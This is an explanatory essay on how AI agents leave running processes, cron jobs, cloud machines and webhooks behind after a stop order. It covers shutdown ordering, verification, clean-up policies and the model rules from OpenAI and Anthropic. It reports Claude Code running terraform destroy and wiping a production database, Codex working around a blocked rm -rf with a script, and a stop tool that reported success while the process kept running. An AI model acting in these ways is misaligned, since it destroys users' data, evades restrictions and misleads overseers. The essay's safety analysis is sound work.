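In the main comparison, the worker first confirmed that it had scheduled an action. The test program then made a cut, a cut and a fence, or neither, and sent a cancellation. The worker acknowledged the cancellation and attempted the action anyway.

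| What the test program did besides cancelling | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cut | 1 | Accepted |
| Cut and fence | 2 | Refused in both |
| Cut and fence, then a restart of the ledger | 1 | Refused |
| Cut and fence, with a second process holding an outdated copy of the ledger | 1 | Refused |

The worker had scheduled the action before the cases diverged, so the fence caused the difference. The other ten cases tested matters such as lost evidence, shared permissions and open handoffs. All 17 had the outcome that Zhu and Wang had specified, and the two with missing evidence stayed Indeterminate. A separately written checker agreed on all 17 records. It also rejected 44 altered records, even though Zhu and Wang had recalculated the checksums to match the changes.

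This is good evidence that the program follows its design, but not evidence about cron, GitHub or AWS, as Zhu and Wang acknowledge. Each real service would need an adapter that supplies the fence, the complete scan and the receipts, and they have not tested any.

### Records from the start and the order of shutdown

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a simpler design called coordinated shutdown. Lu writes about testing AI systems safely and reports no trials of the design, but it would suit processes and jobs left over from ordinary work equally well.

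In Lu's design, the environment records each piece of work when an agent starts or delegates it, along with the permissions it uses, and the agents can't change these records. When somebody orders a stop, a controller uses the records to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It also disables saved instructions and changed settings that could restart the work, and it may have to stop work that other agents have begun because of those instructions or settings.

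Lu's records list things that agents started, whereas Zhu and Wang's manifest lists places to look. A record would identify the agent's line in a cron table full of the user's own lines, which a scan of the table can't do. But if a setup script added a line without the environment recording it, only the scan would find it. Lu acknowledges that incomplete records make it harder to stop only the affected work, so a shutdown may interrupt unrelated tasks.

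The order of the steps matters because stopping an agent can itself start something. Lu's example is a program that launches a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. In the build example, the agent might have set up a watchdog that rents a replacement test machine whenever the monitoring loop stops signaling. If the controller stops the loop first, the watchdog rents a machine after the user has said "stop", so the controller has to disable the watchdog before stopping the loop. If a service has to stay up, a trusted replacement should take over before the agent stops.

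A lease also reacts to silence, but it ends work when the renewals stop, whereas a watchdog triggers a new action. A harness can therefore crash without triggering anything new if all its long-lived work depends on leases and none depends on watchdogs.

After the shutdown, an independent verifier looks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. The software that carried out the shutdown must not be able to alter the verifier's criteria or records. Claude Code's `TaskStop` shows why this separation is useful, since it reported success while the process was still running. The verifier's job is also easier than the agent's, because detecting a leftover cron line doesn't require understanding why the agent wrote it. Lu advises that in an emergency, stopping should come first and verification afterwards.

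### The verdict on each of the five leftovers

Cron and GitHub don't issue signed statements, and neither has a fence for a single agent task, so neither could support a Quiescent verdict today under Zhu and Wang's strict rules. Zhu and Wang's three categories are still useful for judging the evidence that a user or harness can collect. Suppose the user types "stop" at 12:00 and begins checking at 12:03.

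The development server is still running, so the verdict is Not-Quiescent. If the harness put the server in a cgroup and then kills it, an empty cgroup is good evidence that this part of the task has ended. If the user wants to keep the server, a new permission would take it out of the stopped task, and the rest could still become Quiescent.

The verdict on the monitoring loop depends on where the harness looks. If the process group is empty, the verdict is Indeterminate, because the loop may have moved to its own group when it detached. An empty cgroup would show that the loop was no longer running if the harness had created the cgroup before the loop started. If the harness finds the loop, the verdict is Not-Quiescent until the loop ends.

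The cron line makes the task Not-Quiescent even though nothing is running at 12:03. After deleting the line, the user also has to check that the 12:00 run has ended. If the agent could use `sudo`, root's cron table also belongs on the manifest, and the verdict is Indeterminate until somebody has read that table.

The cloud test machine is also Not-Quiescent while it is running. When the harness asks AWS to terminate it, the machine goes into the `shutting-down` state. This shows only that AWS has accepted the request, so the harness should wait for `terminated`. A tag search with no results would leave the verdict Indeterminate because the search misses untagged machines.

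It is harder to be sure that nothing is running if the harness crashed after requesting the machine but before recording the outcome. An immediate search may come too early to find anything. AWS lets a program attach its own identifier, called a client token, to a launch request and later search for machines by that token. If the harness saved the token before sending the request, it can search for that launch after restarting.

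The webhook is Not-Quiescent while it is registered. After the user deletes it, a message may still be in transit or waiting at the receiver, so the receiver needs a check too. If the user revoked the agent's token first and nobody else has administrator access, the webhooks can't be listed and the verdict is Indeterminate.

The same order of priority determines how the five results combine. One live cron line makes the whole task Not-Quiescent, even if the user has cleaned up everything else. If the user can't read the list of webhooks but has dealt with the other four, the whole task is Indeterminate.

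### A certificate and its list of places

The main objection to Zhu and Wang's certificate is that the verifier checks only the places listed in the manifest, so it will miss anything the agent left elsewhere.

Their reply is convincing for places that are on the manifest but can't be inspected. Suppose a service offers no complete list of its jobs and no way to block them. It might have nothing left from the task, or it might have a delayed job that will run tomorrow, and the two cases look the same from outside. A verifier that returned Quiescent would be wrong if there were a delayed job, and one that never did would be too cautious if there weren't. A better verifier wouldn't help, because it would have the same evidence. Zhu and Wang therefore require an Indeterminate verdict, which at least lets the user see which service is the problem.

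The objection still stands for places that aren't on the manifest. Their proof assumes that the manifest is complete, and they leave it to people to review it before use and audit it later. Suppose a setup script finds a key for a second cloud provider in a configuration file and uses it to create a nightly job. Every listed system could correctly report that it has nothing left, and the verifier would issue a certificate while the job kept running.

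The practical remedy is to limit where the agent can act, which also limits what the manifest must cover. An agent in a container with one repository token, one cloud role and no other network access can reach only a few places, and an administrator can list them from its permissions without relying on the agent's memory. An agent that runs on a laptop under the user's own account can reach every service where the user has a saved login. Nobody is likely to write a complete manifest for that, so the accurate verdict will usually be Indeterminate.

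The user can still make a narrower statement that names the places checked and the time. For example, the user could say that at 12:20 the task's cgroup had no live processes, neither the user's nor root's cron table contained the task's line, the task's test machine was `terminated`, and the repository had no webhooks. Lu points out that a successful check confirms only the conditions that somebody checked.

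## Which leftovers should be removed

Before removing any leftovers, an agent has to work out what the user meant by "stop", who created each item and whether anybody still uses it. Even a complete list of leftovers doesn't show which ones the user wants gone. The development server may be open in the user's browser, and the test machine may hold the only copy of a log that a colleague needs.

### What "stop" can mean

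In the build example, the user may only want the agent to end its current step, perhaps because it is editing the wrong file. They may want to end the task because the build no longer needs watching, or they may want the agent to undo what it set up and leave the machine and accounts as they were.

| Leftover | End the current step | End the task | Undo what the task set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development server | Keeps running | Ends, unless the user is using it | Ends |
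| Monitoring loop | Keeps running | Ends | Ends, and the agent deletes the script |
| Cron line | Stays | The agent disables or deletes it | The agent deletes the line and the script it calls |
| Cloud test machine | Keeps running | Stops, but keeps its disk | The agent terminates it and deletes its disks and addresses |
| Repository webhook | Stays | The agent switches it off | The agent deletes it |

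Ending the task and undoing it differ mainly in what happens to stored data. An agent can't take back a message or recover money already spent. Undoing can also do new damage, because restoring the cron table from a copy made before the task would delete any line the user had added since. The agent should therefore remove only its own line.

The wording of the request helps a little in deciding what to remove. "Stop watching the build" covers the loop and the cron line, and probably the webhook, but not the server. Often the user has no view on a particular leftover because they don't know it exists. If they never heard about the webhook, their silence doesn't mean they want to keep it.

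When it is unclear whether the user wants to stop the whole task or only one step, a reasonable default is to end the task in a way the user can reverse. The agent stops whatever is still acting or costing money, keeps the data, and asks about the rest. If the user only wanted to interrupt one step, they lose a few minutes restarting what the agent stopped.

### Rules that OpenAI and Anthropic give their models

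OpenAI describes how it intends its models to behave in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says models need judgement for situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Leftover processes and jobs are a common example of such situations, because people who ask an agent to watch a build usually don't mention clean-up.

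Several rules in the new version bear on leftovers:

- **Side effects.** The principle "Control and communicate side effects" now has clearer guidance on authorisation, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). OpenAI also moved it from root level, which users can't override, to user level, which they can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the move, though it may change little in practice.
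- **Tests and simulations.** A model must treat its side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. An agent that thinks it is in a simulation should therefore assume that a machine it rents will produce a real bill.
- **Scope and time.** Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in which the model books a business trip to London. It first proposes limits, a $4,000 budget and 24 hours to finish, and must then stay within them even if going further would help the user.
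- **Predicted wishes.** A model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it must not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have made.
- **Stop orders.** By Mowshowitz's account, a model must actively support attempts to correct it or shut it down, and must make its actions easy to follow.

The limits on the London trip suggest that a cron job should not outlast the time agreed for its task. They also apply to clean-up, so an agent that finds an idle machine from someone else's project has no authority to delete it, however wasteful it looks.

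The rule on predictions matters when an agent is fairly sure the user wants the development server gone. The agent can say so and ask for confirmation. The October 2025 version of the Spec already used the example of an assistant that misreads a request and deletes all the files, and recommended clarifying questions for such cases (OpenAI, 2025).

Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell and Carlsmith, asks Claude not to actively undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans" who act as a check on AI, for example by telling it to stop an action. This rule takes priority over Claude's other values, though it doesn't require Claude to obey every user. An agent that restarted its monitoring loop after a stop order would clearly break the rule, but one that forgot to remove its cron job is harder to judge, because it hasn't actively undermined anyone.

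Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgement to fixed rules, but think clear rules make most sense when errors are severe enough that predictability becomes critical. Deleting a database by mistake is much more severe than killing a build check by mistake, so a harness could reasonably require approval for every deletion of stored data and leave the build check to the model's judgement.

These rules protect a person's ability to stop an agent, but they don't specify whether "stop" includes removing a webhook. They also describe intended behavior, and OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude.

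### A clean-up that deleted a production database

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data and machine-learning engineering. On 26 February 2026, he stopped Claude Code partway through a job on AWS and asked it to remove what it had created. The clean-up destroyed the platform that ran his courses, along with 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

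Grigorev gives the sequence of events in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, adds some details.

1. Grigorev was moving the website of a second project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. Claude Code advised him to keep it separate. He added it to the Terraform configuration that already managed the course platform, which he thought would save $5 to $10 a month.
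2. At about 10 pm he had the agent run Terraform on a new laptop. The state file, Terraform's record of what it manages, was still on his old computer. Terraform therefore found no existing resources and planned to create about a hundred, where he expected five or six.
3. The agent was running without permission prompts and had already begun creating them. Grigorev stopped it and cancelled the run, but some duplicates now existed.
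4. He told the agent to identify the new resources with AWS's command-line tool, show him the list, and delete only those. The agent reported that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them.
5. Thinking the clean-up was finished, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer as an archive and told the agent about it, so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the one for production. Grigorev didn't notice.
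6. The agent was in fact still deleting duplicates. It proposed `terraform destroy`, on the grounds that Terraform should remove what Terraform had created. This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it go ahead.

The command deleted the private network, the container cluster, the load balancers, the machine used for remote access and the database, which had 1,943,200 rows in one table. The automatic backups disappeared with the database. Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS found a copy of the database that he couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

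Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that the command wiped both sites. But Grigorev's own account mentions only the course platform being destroyed, and he was still moving the other site to AWS.

### Where proof of ownership was missing

Grigorev was right to tell the agent to list the new resources and delete only those. But the agent then switched to `terraform destroy`, which doesn't use such a list and deletes every resource in the current state file. Nobody checked that the file still described the duplicates.

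Before the archive arrived, the state file covered only what the cancelled run had created, so the same command would have been a fairly safe way to remove the duplicates. Once the production file was in place, the command removed the production resources. The command doesn't name any resources, so it would have looked the same either way.

Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to the setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the production database was at risk only after the missing state file was restored. Even the correct state file lists only the resources Terraform manages and doesn't record which run created them.

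Either of two checks would probably have prevented the loss:

- **Compare the lists.** `terraform plan -destroy` prints everything that a destroy would delete. The production database would have been on that printout but not on a correct list of duplicates. Terraform normally shows this plan before a destroy and waits for the user to type "yes", but Grigorev's timeline describes an auto-approved command, which skips the wait.
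- **Compare creation times.** The cancelled run had started at about 10 pm. AWS had backed up the production database at 2 am that day, so the database was at least 20 hours older than any duplicate.

Asking the user did not help here. Grigorev accepted the proposal, but it didn't name what the agent was about to delete. He blames himself for approving it rather than blaming Claude.

He has since turned on deletion protection in Terraform and AWS, moved the state file to shared storage, and set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs destructive commands himself.

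In the Rootly interview, Grigorev doubts that blocking particular commands is enough. He mentions a post about Codex, which couldn't run `rm -rf` and instead wrote a Python script that deleted the same files. Under OpenAI's new Model Spec, models should not get around restrictions by indirect means, but an agent without production credentials can't delete production resources whether or not it follows that rule. Grigorev agrees that withholding credentials is the stronger protection, though he kept both projects in one AWS account because separate accounts seemed like too much work for one person.

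### Killing processes by name

The same mistake is possible on a single machine. In *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, Cursor's staff advised the user to end four leftover test runs with `pkill -f 'bun test'`. This command signals every process whose command line matches `bun test`, so it would also end a test the user had just started in another project, or one that another agent session was waiting for.

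The discussion doesn't mention any such accident, and staff also suggested killing the processes by PID for more control. That takes a little longer:

1. `pgrep -af 'bun test'` lists the matching processes with their full command lines.
2. `ps -o pid,lstart,tty,args -p <PID>` shows when a process started and whether it has a terminal.
3. `readlink /proc/<PID>/cwd` shows which folder it is working in.
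4. `kill <PID>` ends the ones that match the agent's work.

In the reported case, the processes had been running for a long time, had no terminal, and matched commands from an earlier agent session. Together, these are good evidence that the processes belonged to the agent. The words "bun test" would not be enough on their own. Removing a process by mistake would also do less harm than in Grigorev's case, because the user can run a test again.

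### Five clean-up policies

| Policy | Where it works well | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Remove everything | A container or cloud account created for one task | Deleting things that other people made or use |
| Remove only what is provably the task's | Items with a marker or a creation record | Leaving unmarked items running; deleting marked items that someone now relies on |
| Ask the user | Items that somebody may still be using | Getting no answer, or an approval based on too little information |
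| Suspend first, delete later | Items that hold data or cost a lot | Interrupting something in use; forgetting the suspended item |
| Let leases expire | Checks and test machines with a predictable lifetime | Ending work that someone still wants; missing anything that doesn't check its lease |

Removing only items that the task provably created would have protected Grigorev's database. But someone else may now be using an item the task created, so an agent also needs evidence about current use, such as recent connections to the server or successful webhook deliveries.

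How long an agent should wait for an answer depends on the costs. Let *p* be the chance that someone still needs the item, *L* the loss if the agent deletes it anyway, and *c* the cost of keeping it until the user replies. Deleting it at once is cheaper on average only if

*p* × *L* < *c*

Suppose the cloud test machine costs ten cents an hour and the user replies within a day, so *c* is $2.40. If its disk holds results that would take $150 of work to reproduce, immediate deletion makes sense only if the chance that someone needs them is below 1.6%. If the agent stops the machine while waiting for the reply, only the disk still costs money. At an assumed $4 a month, that is about 13 cents a day, and the threshold falls below 0.1%.

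Waiting a day for an answer could cost thousands of dollars if the machines are as expensive as those in the DN42 case. Stopping them immediately would end most of the charges without deleting their disks. For the monitoring loop, *L* is close to zero because anyone who misses it can restart it, so the agent can simply kill it.

Suspending works differently for each leftover:

| Leftover | How to suspend it | What suspending doesn't solve |
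|---|---|---|
| Server or loop | `kill -STOP <PID>`, or freeze its cgroup | It keeps its memory, and the server keeps its port |
| Cron line | Put `#` in front of it | A run that has already started continues |
| Cloud test machine | Stop it | Disk charges continue, and anything held only in memory is lost |
| GitHub webhook | Switch off "Active" in its settings | GitHub doesn't later send the events it missed |

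A suspended item needs a deletion date, or it becomes another forgotten resource. Every night, for example, Grigorev's new backup routine creates a test database from the latest backup, checks that it can read the data, and stops the database. It then deletes the previous night's copy, so only one remains. AWS's database service automatically restarts a stopped database after seven days, and the routine deletes each copy before that happens.

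Saving a copy first can make deletion almost as easy to reverse as suspension. An agent that records its cron line before deleting it can restore it in seconds. It can also save a webhook's address and list of events, but GitHub doesn't show the webhook's secret, so the user would have to set a new one.

### A hand-over list

An agent can make the decision much easier by ending each task with a list of what is still running. For the build example, it might look like this:

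| Still active | Identifier | Purpose | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development server | PID 4110, started 11:02 | Shows the site in the browser | `kill 4110` |
| Monitoring loop | PID 4120, started 11:04 | Checks the build every minute | `kill 4120` |
| Cron line | `/home/user/check-build.sh` | Checks the build every five minutes | Delete the line with `crontab -e` |
| Cloud test machine | Instance ID and Region; $0.10 an hour | Runs the tests | `aws ec2 terminate-instances` with the ID and Region |
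| Webhook | Repository and webhook ID | Reports new pushes | `gh api -X DELETE repos/OWNER/REPO/hooks/ID` |

With this table, the user can reply "keep the server and remove the rest". They also learn, perhaps for the first time, that the webhook exists. The purpose column is the hardest to reconstruct later, because a process table or cloud inventory shows what exists but rarely why. The Cursor user with the leftover test runs asked for something similar, a panel where users could at least see and kill the agent's background processes.

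The main objection is that an agent's account may be incomplete. An agent may not know what a setup script started, and in a long conversation the harness may have summarized the early steps and left out a server. The list can also include a false tool result. For example, after Claude Code's faulty `TaskStop`, an honest agent would have reported that the server had stopped. If the harness crashes, the agent never writes a list.

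The harness should therefore keep the list, adding each item when the agent starts it. When the task ends, the harness can compare the list with the task's cgroup, the cron tables and the cloud account, and the agent can say what each item is for. If the harness finds something the agent didn't mention, it should mark the item as unexplained and not delete it automatically. If the agent mentions something the harness can't find, the item may have ended or may be somewhere the harness didn't check.

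Whoever uses the list later, whether a person or another agent, should check each item again before removing it. The start times guard against reused PIDs, but a colleague may have begun using the test machine overnight, after the list was written.
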